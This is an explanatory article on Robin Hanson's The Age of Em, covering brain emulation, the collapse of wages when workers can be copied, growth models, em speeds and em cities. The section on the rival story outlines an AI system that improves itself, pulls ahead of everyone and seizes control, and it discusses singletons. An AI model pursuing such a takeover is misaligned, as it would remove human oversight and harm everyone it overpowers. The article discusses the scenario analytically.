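# The Age of Em: Robin Hanson's Brain-Emulation Economy as an Alternative to AI Takeover

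## What is the brain-emulation economy, and what is it an alternative to?

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts how the world would change if we could build a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think, talk and work as that person would. Such a model is called a whole brain emulation, which Hanson shortens to "em". An em could hold a job, and anyone with spare hardware could copy it, so skilled workers would become as easy to multiply as any other software. Hanson predicts that the economy would then double in size every few weeks, and that nearly all ems would earn little more than the cost of the computers they run on (the next section explains why). Ems would live in a few hot, crowded cities and do most of their work in virtual offices. Biological humans would live comfortably off their investments, at the margins of this economy.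 The era may last only a year or two of calendar time.

Nobody takes over the world in Hanson's brain-emulation economy, unlike in the best-known story about advanced AI, in which one system outgrows everybody else and ends up in charge. Hanson thinks that story is unlikely.

Hanson has an unusual mix of training. He spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, and a short biography in Reason dates his work as an AI researcher to 1984 to 1993. He has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science. When the book came out, he was teaching economics at George Mason University and had a second post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The book reflects this range. In one of its best-known reviews, Slate Star Codex's long *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander found loving descriptions of the pipes that will cool em buildings and two pages on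 how people of the far future will swear.

### Porting a mind

Hanson set out the basic idea in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he called an em an "upload". Suppose neuroscientists can model each type of small unit in a brain, such as a synapse, cell or cluster of cells. Each model must capture how the unit's internal state changes, and what it passes on, when signals arrive, but the neuroscientists need not know what the units achieve together. Suppose they can also take a real brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer running the unit models, joined in the recorded pattern, should then respond to any input much as the original brain would have done. Hanson thought good enough unit models exist because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and brain states survive small disturbances, so a model can miss a good deal of detail and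 still behave correctly. He granted that such a model might be hard to find.

Hanson compares emulating a brain to porting software, and building human-level AI from scratch to rewriting it. A programmer who wants an old program on a new machine can rewrite it, which requires understanding what every part does. Alternatively, as Hanson told the interviewer Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the programmer can write an emulator, which makes the new machine look like the old one so that the old program runs unchanged. As Hanson wrote in 1994, "One can port software without understanding it", provided one understands the language it was written in. That condition is hard to meet for brains, because nobody has a manual for neurons like the ones engineers write for computers.

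The book's first assumption is that a human brain can be ported to a computer. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the Singularity Summit, Hanson (2012) listed the three technologies this requires: fast parallel computers, scanners that resolve brain tissue in fine spatial and chemical detail, and models of every type of brain cell. The second assumption is that the hardware gets cheap enough for ems to compete for ordinary jobs, perhaps within a century.

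Third, Hanson supposes that when ems arrive, people still understand very little about how a mind is organised. In the 2012 talk he called an em "a big opaque black box". Its operators can switch it on and off, copy it, erase it, run it faster or slower, and make a limited set of small adjustments, which Hanson calls tweaks. They cannot cut out the part that is good at music and use it alone, or merge two copies whose experiences have diverged.

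This last assumption goes with the expectation that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems appear, which leaves a long period in which em labour is worth buying. (A later section covers the dispute over whether emulation would come first.) The assumption also keeps ems human. They fall in love, argue and gossip, so an economist who knows something about how people behave can claim to know something about them. Hanson wrote in 1994 that once people learn to modify minds substantially, the upload era is over and it becomes "particularly hard to project" any further.

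Hanson leaves out the question most people ask first, whether an em would feel anything. In 1994 he observed that an upload must act as if it feels, since it acts like the original person, and that many people would therefore believe it does. In the 2012 talk he named consciousness and personal identity among the things he was not going to discuss. The omission is reasonable for the economics, because employers pay for what a worker does, but the question matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether the em world is a good one.

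### The story the book stands against

In the rival story, roughly, a research group builds an AI system that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one, so the gains compound, and within days or weeks it is far ahead of every competitor and government. It then uses that lead to develop whatever weapons or tools it needs, and takes control. Writers on AI call the runaway stage a local intelligence explosion, or "foom", where "local" means that the growth happens inside one project while the rest of the economy carries on as before. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson described believers in a machine that makes a whole series of breakthroughs "by itself, unnoticed, within a week". In *The Age of Em*, he says that the idea looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

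Alexander took some offence at that. He replied that, without the lone genius and the secret lair, the story is that some group, perhaps Google or a university, builds an AI that can edit its own source code, and its intelligence then grows rapidly. He found this no stranger than Hanson's own belief that most of civilisation could pass from humans to ems in a year or two. He has a point, since the comic-book line is a joke about how the story sounds. Hanson's real case against local explosions rests on arguments about how innovation spreads, which a later section covers.

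A successful takeover would produce what the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else were strong enough to thwart it, but so could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. A singleton could be good or bad, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that civilisation would end up with one.

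A multipolar outcome is the opposite case, a future in which many powerful agents compete and none is in control. Hanson's em economy is multipolar, with rival cities and firms and large families of copies. In such a future, no single mistake or malign goal can decide everything, but that doesn't settle whether it is safer. Bostrom had already argued that only a singleton can be relied on to solve certain coordination problems, including arms races and evolutionary pressures that push a whole population into a state nobody wanted. One of his examples, taken from a model by Hanson, was a race to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone is racing for.

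Ems themselves do less to produce the multipolar result than a quick reading of the book suggests. Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes an upload that becomes superintelligent and achieves world domination, so brain emulation does not rule out a takeover. Much of the competition in Hanson's scenario comes from his additional assumption that markets are competitive and regulation is light. In the 2012 talk, he said he was not claiming that there would be no concentrations of power, only that supply and demand is the best reference point economists have. He does, however, expect the em economy to double many times before anyone writes human-level AI software, and he argues that such AI, arriving in so large an economy, is "quite unlikely to explode in one small place".

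### From a magazine article to a paperback

Most of the scenario was already in the 1994 paper, which appeared in *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped that technology would carry them past their biological limits. Hanson had discussed the ideas on the Extropians' mailing list, and the friends he thanked include the novelist Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paper covers falling wages, a population explosion and the return of Darwinian selection on human values. It also describes people 7 millimetres tall who think about 260 times faster than we do, and discusses which of a friend's copies should get a Christmas card. Hanson argued that the future is mostly fog, but that this transition shows through it like a "crack of dawn" because its consequences follow whatever happens in the years before. He closed by advising readers to own shares and property so that a collapse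 in wages would not ruin them, and he gave the same advice in the book 22 years later.

The idea reached a wider public around 2008. In his *IEEE Spectrum* article, Hanson introduced engineers to emulation through economic history, arguing that growth has sped up suddenly at least twice before, at the start of farming and again with industry. In the printed version he says of the next such break, "I expect it", but he complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this was a bit too bold and that his last draft had said only that it "may" come. In a book chapter, *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) argued that economists should study the subject because technologists can foresee a technology in some detail but then rely on amateur intuitions about society to guess what it will do.

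He also debated the matter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely identified with the takeover story. The collected essays by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues include Hanson's "AI Go Foom" and "Emulations Go Foom", and two replies on emulation by Carl Shulman. A passage in *The Age of Em* lightly rewords the title of another of Hanson's essays there, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", and treats deleting a copy made a few hours earlier as a rather small loss. The reviewer in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* commented only "Really?" after quoting the passage.

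Oxford University Press published the hardback in June 2016 and a revised paperback in June 2018. Hanson kept a file of possible additions after submitting the final text, and the paperback has 18% more words and over 42% more citations. Its new preface, which he posted on Overcoming Bias as *Age of Em Paperback*, lists five new sections (Anthropomorphize, Motivation, Slavery, Foom and After Ems), though the book's website counts four. Hanson also explained there that he never says whether he loves or hates the em world because critics could then dismiss his analysis as bent to reach the conclusion he wanted. He added that in more than 100 talks, every audience had raised questions of value without his help.

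### One scenario, worked out in full

Hanson's method is unusual for writing about the future. He takes the em assumptions as given, applies standard results from economics and other sciences to one area of life after another, and combines the answers into a single consistent scenario. He picks the option that looks clearly most likely or, when several look about equally good, the one that is easiest to analyse, which he described to Fitch as "looking for the keys under the lamppost". He studies the em world after it has settled down and mostly leaves the transition aside. By default, he assumes that present habits nobody can fully explain will continue, so he expects that ems will probably swear, as people do now.

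This approach is partly defensive. Hanson told Fitch that he risked becoming an eccentric who makes too many idiosyncratic judgements at once, so he allowed himself one strange assumption, already common in science fiction, and tried to be conventional about everything else.

Hanson thinks a society can be forecast this way. He cites a collection of a thousand scored technology forecasts that did significantly better than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead, and an engineer, John Watkins, who described the year 2000 from 1900. Alexander judged eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. The others included strawberries as large as apples and an English alphabet without C, X and Q. Alexander pointed out that the alphabet prediction should worry Hanson, because Watkins assumed that people will drop whatever is inefficient, and Hanson often assumes that competition will push ems towards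 the best institutions. The successes in the larger collection are mostly numerical estimates over a few decades, which are decent evidence that trends in a technology are predictable but weak evidence that a whole civilisation is.

Hanson put the chance that his exact scenario comes true at much less than one in a thousand. He expected the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of possible futures if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without taking them for granted. In the 2018 preface, he gave "at least a 5% chance" that something like ems will be the first human-level machine intelligence and that he is mostly right about what follows.

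Hanson's estimates imply a rough probability that the book's assumptions hold. In 2016 he gave the book at least a 10% chance of proving useful, and at least a 30% chance if its assumptions hold. If those figures are exact and the book is useless when its assumptions fail, dividing 10% by 30% gives the assumptions about a one in three chance. Using his 2018 figure of 5% instead of 10% gives one in six. He may have become less confident, or the change may only reflect wording, since the 2018 claim explicitly requires ems to arrive first, while the 2016 claim left room for the book to be useful in a world without them. Hanson defends the lower figure by arguing that if twenty books about the future are worth having, one of them can cover a 5% scenario.

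The most careful comments on the method come from the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He notes that professional scenario planners write several scenarios to map the range of what could happen, while Hanson writes one. That exposes him to the conjunction problem: each uncertain detail he adds makes the whole story less likely, but more convincing to most readers. If each detail has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, ten details together have a chance of about 35%, and 66 details, far fewer than Hanson's book contains, have a chance below one in a thousand.

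Planners answer that none of their scenarios should stand alone. Hanson answers that his is in the middle of a large group of similar futures, so understanding it tells us something about the others. Sandberg has some sympathy with this. He compares the book to Eric Drexler's detailed designs for nanotechnology, and thinks that so much concrete detail makes people take the future more seriously than a vague utopia or dystopia would. But how far the group extends has to be tested. Sandberg suggests starting from Hanson's baseline and looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would overturn the result, for example by making individual em lives precious or slowing the pace of change.

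Sandberg also faults Hanson for doing too little to show that brain emulation is plausible, and expects experts to dispute some of what the book treats as settled, such as its generalisations about foragers and farmers. He has most confidence in the economics of copying. Once money can buy more workers almost as directly as it buys machines, growth should accelerate sharply, whatever the sociological details. Sandberg thinks this holds whether the copied workers are ems or AI.

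## Why would wages fall to subsistence when workers can be copied?

Skilled workers earn good money partly because they take so long to raise and train. A lawyer takes about 25 years, so the supply of lawyers can't grow quickly when legal fees rise. Copying removes that delay. In his 1994 paper, Hanson considered a contract lawyer who has become an em, and concluded that pay in her trade would fall close to the lowest wage that any capable em would accept.

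### One contract lawyer

Suppose this lawyer doesn't care whether more people like her exist, and somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep whatever the two can't share, such as her job, her spouse or a painting, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she believed the copy's life would be worth living. Since the copy can also practise law, whether it would be depends mostly on whether a lawyer's wage, plus interest on any savings the copy starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

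If the wage is high enough, the copy doesn't need savings. An investor can lend her the price of a new brain and body, and she can repay the loan out of her pay and still find life worth living. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, an em's hardware costs $15,000 a year to rent, and this lawyer insists on another $10,000 to spend as she likes. Each new copy then earns $75,000 a year more than she needs, which she and the lender can divide between them. So investors pay for more copies, who compete for the same contracts and push pay down to $80,000, then to $50,000. Copying stays profitable until pay reaches $25,000. The lawyer's feelings about her copies, such as enjoying their company or resenting the competition, would raise or lower the minimum pay she accepts, but there would still be a minimum.

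Many ems, perhaps most, might refuse to copy themselves on these terms. Their refusal doesn't protect the wage, because the few who agree can supply as many lawyers as clients will hire. This is the main difference from an ordinary labour market, where a person willing to work for very little can fill only one job. Hanson's argument requires only that there are too many willing ems for them to conspire to keep pay high. Many of the earlier lawyers would then lose their work even though there were more contract lawyers, and a large share of the new ones would be copies of the same woman.

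The argument extends to trades in which no em has any training. Investors can lend a willing em the money to learn the job if the wage exceeds the cost of that training plus what the em needs. Several things would slow this process. People learn most of a job from their colleagues, who would at first be mostly human. Early ems may lack good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers. A big family of copies also thinks alike, which is a handicap in creative work but may help in contract law, where clients value a standard product with a reputation.

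### Where the fall stops

Hanson distinguished two limits at which pay could stop falling. At a values limit, almost no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. The lawyer in the example sets a values limit of $25,000, because she wants $10,000 on top of the cost of her hardware. At a subsistence limit, cutting ems' standard of living any further would make them so much less productive that their pay wouldn't cover even the lower standard.

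Hanson granted that wages would stop falling before they reached subsistence if people's values stayed as they are, since few people who would make productive ems would work for so little. But he expected values to change. A lawyer willing to work for $16,000 undercuts one who wants $25,000 and gets copied more, so those copies soon make up most of the profession. This step is the most speculative in the argument, since it needs people who are both very capable and content with very little, though a few would be enough if each could be copied a million times.

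Hanson expected ems to keep some "frills" even at subsistence wages, because competition would remove only those that don't raise productivity enough to cover their cost. For example, a lawyer's subsistence wage would include the cost of her rest if being rested helped her draft better contracts.

### Land and hardware

Economists know of an earlier period when wages stayed near subsistence. The economist Anton Korinek describes it with a production function, a formula that gives total output from the inputs to production. As Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, sets it out, the Malthusian economy before industry had the form

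Y = A F(T, L)

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, T is land and L is labour. Technology barely moved and nobody could make more land, but people could have more children. Each extra worker had less land to work with and so added less to the harvest. The population grew until the last worker added only enough to keep one person alive.

With industrialisation, the formula became Y = A F(K, L), where K is capital such as machines and buildings. Capital could grow faster than the population, so labour became the scarce input. Korinek estimates that output and wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold as a result. For an economy with machines that can do any human job, he writes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is those machines, added to L because they are perfect substitutes for human labour.

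Ems play the role of M. As in the Malthusian economy, workers multiply until another one is barely worth having, but land no longer has to run short for this to happen. The capital that ems work with can grow along with their numbers, so output can keep rising while pay stays at the cost of one more worker. That cost can also fall, because an em's subsistence depends on computers, which get cheaper every year, whereas a farm labourer's depended on food, which didn't get much cheaper from one century to the next.

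### Hanson's growth model

The formal version of the argument is a model of economic growth that Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, built from standard parts. Hanson, in *The Economics of Science Fiction*, an online list of his work on such subjects, dates it to October 1998. Output is

Y = A Lᵅ Kᵝ Mᵞ

This time M stands for ordinary computers and K for all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson uses an α of 0.25, so 1% more labour gives about 0.25% more output.

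Hanson then writes L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines, ems or otherwise, that are intelligent enough to replace people. In this model, ordinary computers (M) complement people, because adding more of them makes an extra worker more valuable. Adding intelligent machines makes an extra worker less valuable, because the machines count as workers. Both kinds of computer have the same price P, which falls steadily.

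The next step is to find what a computer must earn. An investor who buys one gives up the interest that the money would have earned elsewhere, and also loses money as the price of computers falls. To be worth buying, the computer has to make up for both, so its yearly earnings must equal

(I − ln′P) P

where I is the interest rate and ln′P is the growth rate of the computer's price, which is negative when the price is falling. If a machine costs $10,000, interest is 5%, and prices halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35% a year), it has to earn about $4,000 a year. This is its rental cost.

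While computers are expensive, renting an intelligent machine costs more than hiring a person, so nobody builds any and U is zero. Wages are then proportional to output per person and rise as the economy grows. Once the rental cost has fallen to the level of the wage, any wage above that cost would make it profitable to build more machine workers, and investors would do so until the extra labour pushed wages back down. The wage therefore equals the rental cost, (I − ln′P) P. It no longer follows output per person, and unless interest rates rise very quickly, it falls as fast as computer prices do.

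An em's rental cost makes up most of its subsistence, so the model puts the contract-lawyer argument into equations, but it leaves out the lawyer's choice to refuse to make a copy. The model works equally well whether machines repay their own debts or investors own them, so it assumes that the values limit doesn't apply.

Hanson checked whether the result depends on machines becoming able to do every job at once. In a second version of his model, jobs are ranked by how much better people are at them than computers, and computers take over from the bottom. Human wages then equal the rental cost of a computer multiplied by the human advantage in the job at the border between human and computer work. Wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices if that advantage has an upper limit, but they can keep rising if it grows without limit and quickly enough as computers move up the ranking.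 They can also rise if customers keep spending a steady share of their income on service by a real human.

### What a mind might cost to run

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) is about AI, but it gives the figures needed for a rough estimate of an em's rental cost. It uses an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²² a year, and a 2023 hardware price of one dollar for 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, a year of thinking at human speed would cost about $15,000.

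Erdil and Besiroglu present the $15,000 as the cost of building one AI worker and quote the hardware price per dollar and per year. Based on their chip data, the $15,000 looks more like a yearly cost. They assume that an H100, then the leading data-centre chip, costs $30,000, uses another $30,000 of energy over three years, and runs at 40% of its capacity. That is $20,000 a year for about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or roughly $12,500 a year per brain.

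The estimate depends heavily on the figure used for the brain's computing power. At 10¹⁶ operations per second, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as the higher end, the same mind costs $150,000 a year, more than most human workers earn. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, and at the top of that range the mind would cost $15 million a year. The lower figures are estimates of the computing that could match what a brain achieves. A biologically detailed emulation may need far more, because engineers who don't know which details of a neuron matter may have to model all of them.

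Hardware has become cheaper since 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu give a halving time of about 2.5 years. Extrapolating that trend to late 2026 reduces the $15,000 to around $6,500 and the $150,000 to around $65,000. The original estimate also leaves out the cost of a robot body and the effect of demand on chip prices.

Strong demand could keep em wages high at first. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If investors wanted billions, they would bid up the rent on existing chips, and ems would earn high wages that went to the chips' owners. Pay would then fall only as fast as factories could build more hardware. Korinek and Suh (2024) find the same pattern for AI in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do every task humans can). Computing hardware may earn very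 high returns until there is enough of it to make it an ordinary investment.

If wages equal the cost of renting hardware, an em earning $15,000 spends it all on hardware. A human who does the same work for the same pay doesn't need the hardware, but has to buy food and housing. If the wage and rental cost were both $150,000, the em would be no better off, but the human would be comfortable.

In Restrepo's model, as in Hanson's, wages settle at or below the value of the computing needed to replace the worker. Yet total human wages end up no lower than they were before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers moving to a zone without AI, where they produce as before and earn the old wage. In an efficient economy, their work must be worth at least that much outside the zone, because otherwise moving them would raise output.

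In Hanson's model, by contrast, human wages fall without end. The two differ because Restrepo assumes that doubling computing and labour doubles output, while Hanson assumes that doubling every input less than doubles it. Hanson's assumption fits a world where a fixed resource, such as land, limits production. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if workers in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Whether human wages collapse therefore depends on what else is scarce. Ems fare poorly in both models, because they have to pay for the computing that sets their wage.

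### What could hold pay up

A government could ban or limit copying. Hanson accepted in 1994 that voters might demand this, but he thought that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow ems and the ban would only delay them. In 2006 he debated the subject by email with the bioethicist James Hughes, who had called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" and wanted strong regulation to slow it down. In the published exchange, *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson replied that wages could stay far above the cost of creating ems only if somebody prevented "the vast majority of uploads from existing at all".

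Hanson is right about the mechanism. As long as a new worker costs $15,000 a year and earns $50,000, somebody will want to make one, and only a limit on numbers can stop them. A minimum wage for ems would also limit numbers, since employers would run fewer of them. Hanson never showed that such limits are impossible, but a government that wanted well-paid ems would have to control copying everywhere that competing goods are made, and keep doing so as the hardware gets cheaper.

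Copy clans, the families of ems copied from one original, might also limit their own numbers. Hanson expected some clans to centralise decisions about new copies so that they could control their prices, as the owner of a popular program does. A clan with a rare talent could keep its pay high this way for as long as nobody could match it. Clans with ordinary skills would find this harder, because each would have to trust its rivals to limit copying too, and investors could pay to train an outsider.

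The cost of training is a more dependable reason for pay to stay above hardware costs. Someone has to pay for an em's education before the first copy can earn anything, and they will do so only if they expect to get the money back. Hanson compared this with software, which sells for much more than the cost of one more copy. The amount training adds to pay depends on how many copies share its cost. If it takes $1 million to train a first-rate lawyer, and 10,000 copies of her each work for ten years, the training adds $10 a year to the price of each copy. With only five copies, it adds $20,000. Specialists in small fields could therefore earn well above subsistence, though much of the difference would go to whoever financed the training. Piracy would reduce their earnings further, since stolen copies are already trained.

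Korinek and Suh set out conditions under which wages survive automation. They divide human work into small tasks, rank the tasks by how much computing they need, and let machines take over everything below a rising threshold. Finished goods need all the tasks, so people who do the remaining ones are valuable as long as there is enough capital to do the automated ones. If one unit of capital does the work of one person, labour stays scarce when capital per worker is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. When machines can do half the tasks, the economy needs more than one unit per worker, and at 90% it needs more than nine. With less than that, people end up doing the same tasks as machines and earn what a unit of capital earns.

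Wages therefore depend on whether capital builds up faster than machines take over tasks. If there is always some harder task left for people, Korinek and Suh find three possible outcomes, which their own parameter values turn into numbers:

| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people | Long-run wages |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% | Grow, at twice the rate of the fall |
| 9% to 18% | Still grow, but more slowly the faster the fall |
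| More than 18% | Collapse to what a unit of capital earns |

In their business-as-usual scenario, the rate is 1% a year and wages grow by about 2% a year, as they have in rich countries over the past century.

If human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines can eventually do all of them, and wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the last task is automated. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, many tasks are automated quickly but the hardest ones take much longer. Wages collapse there too, but they start to recover around the ninth year, when enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

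Ems are a case in which machines can do everything. An em can do whatever mental work its original could do, so once ems also have good bodies, no harder tasks are left for humans. Human wages could still recover if law or custom kept some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, a government can also slow automation to the rate at which wages grow fastest, but the economy eventually loses almost all of its potential output.

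In one extension of their model, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital even when there are always tasks left for people. In another, machines also speed up research, so better technology raises the return on capital, and wages rise with it.

Some economists argue that people will always find work because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Korinek answers that the principle guarantees a gain from trade but not the size of that gain. He points out that horses still have a comparative advantage at something, but the combustion engine has made them far less valuable.

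### Who gets richer

Total wealth can rise while wages fall because the number of workers grows faster than pay shrinks. In Hanson's formula, total wages are a fixed share of output, so if pay falls to a tenth and the workforce grows a hundredfold, total wages and output both rise tenfold. The extra workers also make whatever they work with more valuable. Korinek expects this to favour things that nobody can make more of, such as land, energy and raw materials, whose prices may rise compared with those of computers and labour.

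The owners of capital collect most of the gain, through rent on the hardware, repayments on the loans that paid for copies, and the profits of the firms that employ the copies. In Hanson's model, a person who keeps a constant share of the world's capital has an income that grows with the whole economy, even as that person's wage shrinks towards nothing. A person who owns nothing has only the shrinking wage. Restrepo finds that labour's share of total income falls towards zero even though wages hold up.

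Hanson argued in 1994 that almost everyone could end up better off if a large part of em wages went to repay loans and most people owned some of every kind of capital. The first condition requires courts and lenders that can hold ems to their debts, for instance by refusing loans to any em whose copies have defaulted on purpose. The second requires people to spread their savings, perhaps by trading a share of their future wages for shares in a fund. Hanson admitted that many people might not do this and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake.

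Hughes thought most people had good reason to doubt they would share in the gains. He told Hanson that he owned mutual funds and still felt that unaccountable elites were deciding his future, and he proposed a guaranteed basic income. Korinek also favours redistribution. He thinks a small part of the extra output would be enough to compensate the workers who lose out, but he expects the politics to be difficult. Hanson objected that Hughes hadn't said who should pay whom. In 1994 Hanson himself had suggested taxing ems, which he thought better than banning them, and giving the money to people whose wages had collapsed. He added in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

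## How fast would emulated minds and their economy run?

Unlike a biological brain, an em can run faster if somebody pays for more hardware. Emulating a brain means calculating what each of its small units does in one instant, then in the next, and so on, and many processors can share that work. If one processor steps through a thousand cells in turn, adding a second to take half of them halves the time needed for each instant, so doubling the hardware doubles the em's speed.

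Hanson expects an em's cost to stay proportional to its speed from about a millionth of human speed to about a million times human speed. The rule must eventually fail at higher speeds, because extra processors can't make an em faster once every small unit has its own. It must also fail at lower speeds, because even a very slow em needs memory to hold its state.

Hanson's typical em is a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed. It lives through a year in under nine hours and a 40-year career in about two weeks. If an em costs $15,000 a year at human speed, the rough figure from the last section, a kilo-em costs $15 million per calendar year, but it does a thousand years' work in that time, so each year of work still costs $15,000.

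Employers can therefore choose speeds to suit the work. Hanson expects programmers to run fast, and managers too, because a fast manager can supervise more people. An em who looks after a slow machine gains little from thinking much faster than the machine moves. Ems who work together have to match speeds, since an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience a wait of over an hour while a colleague at human speed finished a five-second sentence. Hanson predicts that ems will cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below. Ems would usually run faster during leisure than at work, so that a break takes up less calendar time.

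### Tiny bodies and short distances

Some ems need physical bodies, and a fast mind gains little from a body that moves at a human pace. In 1994, Hanson estimated what a matching body might be like, assuming that a brain model needs 10¹⁵ instructions per second to run at human speed and that engineers can build its computer from the microscopic mechanical parts Drexler had designed. A human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could then carry a brain that runs about 260 times faster than ours. The body could keep up because its limbs would be about 260 times shorter, so a hand moving as fast as a human hand would have only 1/260 of the distance to cover.

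Such a body would have trouble keeping cool. Its brain would use about 16 watts, slightly less than a human brain, but it would have only about a quarter of a square centimetre of skin, compared with nearly two square metres for an adult human. If it could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would have to reach about 1,500 °C. Hanson wrote that these ems "would glow like Tinkerbell in air", or might live underwater. Bigger, slower bodies could run much cooler with reversible computers, which save energy by running calculations backwards instead of erasing the results.

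Gravity would feel weak to ems running at 260 times human speed. An object takes about 0.04 seconds to fall 7 millimetres, which would feel like ten seconds to them. Hanson imagined them living among miniature trees, under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. In the book, a kilo-em's body is about a millimetre tall.

Most ems would meet in virtual reality instead, where the speed of light limits how far apart they can be. A meeting feels natural only if signals can make the round trip within the participants' reaction time. People take roughly a tenth of a second to react, so a kilo-em takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. Light can travel 15 kilometres and back in that time, which matches the limit Hanson gives for kilo-ems. Scaling that limit to other speeds gives the distances below.

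| Speed compared with a human | Calendar time for one subjective year | Greatest distance for a natural meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 years | Anywhere on Earth |
| 1 | 1 year | 15,000 km |
| 260 | 34 hours | 58 km |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 15 km |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 15 m |

A kilo-em in London who called one in New York would wait at least 37 subjective seconds for each reply. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander points out that a one-hour hypersonic flight would feel like 40 days to a kilo-em.

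These delays are the main reason Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few cities, where they can meet without moving their brains. In 1994 he thought billions of 7-millimetre ems could live comfortably in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. Cooling matters because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which is hard to remove from the middle of a dense city. In Hanson's cities, branching pipes take up about half the volume, and might bring in a slurry of ice and carry away water close to boiling. The hardware would then run nearly as hot as the water. Ems would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware.

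Rapid growth also discourages long-distance trade. If investments double every month, $1 million of goods that spend a month on a ship must sell for $2 million on arrival to match investing the money at home. Hanson therefore expects ems to make most things locally and to have very little interest in travelling to other planets.

### Retiring by slowing down

Hanson expects ems to become mentally inflexible after a few subjective centuries and lose their jobs to younger ems. They could then retire cheaply by running more slowly. In Alexander's example, running at full speed costs $100 a year and an em has saved only $10. Running at a thousandth of full speed would cost 10 cents a year, which the em could pay indefinitely by investing its $10 at 1% interest. At that speed, though, it would experience only about one week every 20 calendar years.

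Interest rates in Hanson's economy would be far above 1%, because they would rise with growth. If savings doubled every month, the interest on about $12 would cover the $100 a year needed to run at human speed. A kilo-em that wanted to retire without slowing down would need $12,000, or 120 subjective years of its living costs. If it slowed to human speed, it would need about $12, or six subjective weeks of its former living costs.

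Slow retirees, however, depend on a world that changes very quickly around them. An em running at a thousandth of human speed would experience less than nine hours of retirement if a war or a financial collapse destroyed its data centre a year after it retired. Hanson accepts that the stability of em civilisation would limit how long slow retirees live.

### Factories that make workers

The em economy's growth depends mainly on how quickly it can make more workers and equipment. Alexander's review gives the impression that the economy would grow quickly because ems think quickly, but Hanson lists this idea among the myths about growth. A kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, costs as much as a thousand ems at human speed and does about as much work, so paying for speed buys no more work than paying for copies.

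Hanson explains this most clearly in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Factories can already double a stock of machines in a few weeks to a few months, but workers are the scarce input, so economies today have to grow mainly through innovation. If factories could make the workers too, twice as many factories with twice as many workers would produce twice as much. Economists write this as

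Y = AK

where Y is yearly output, K is all capital, now including workers, and A is how much output each unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and capital wears out at a rate δ, it grows at the rate sA − δ. This rate doesn't fall as capital builds up.

Hanson estimates how fast capital could reproduce itself by asking how long factories and machine shops take to make machines of the same kind, quantity and value as their own. Slate Star Codex quotes a passage from the book in which he puts the answer at one to three months. He also mentions designs, then two or three decades old, for systems that could copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months. He thinks that with further innovation the economy might double every "year, month, week, or day".

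The factory figures alone don't imply monthly doubling unless people save far more than they do now. If capital reproduces its value in one month, A is 12 a year, and an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output, about what rich countries do, would double every three and a half months. If capital takes three months, the economy would double about every ten months. Even with one-month capital, doubling every month would require reinvesting about 70% of output. That might be possible, since most of the income would go to investors who already have plenty to live on.

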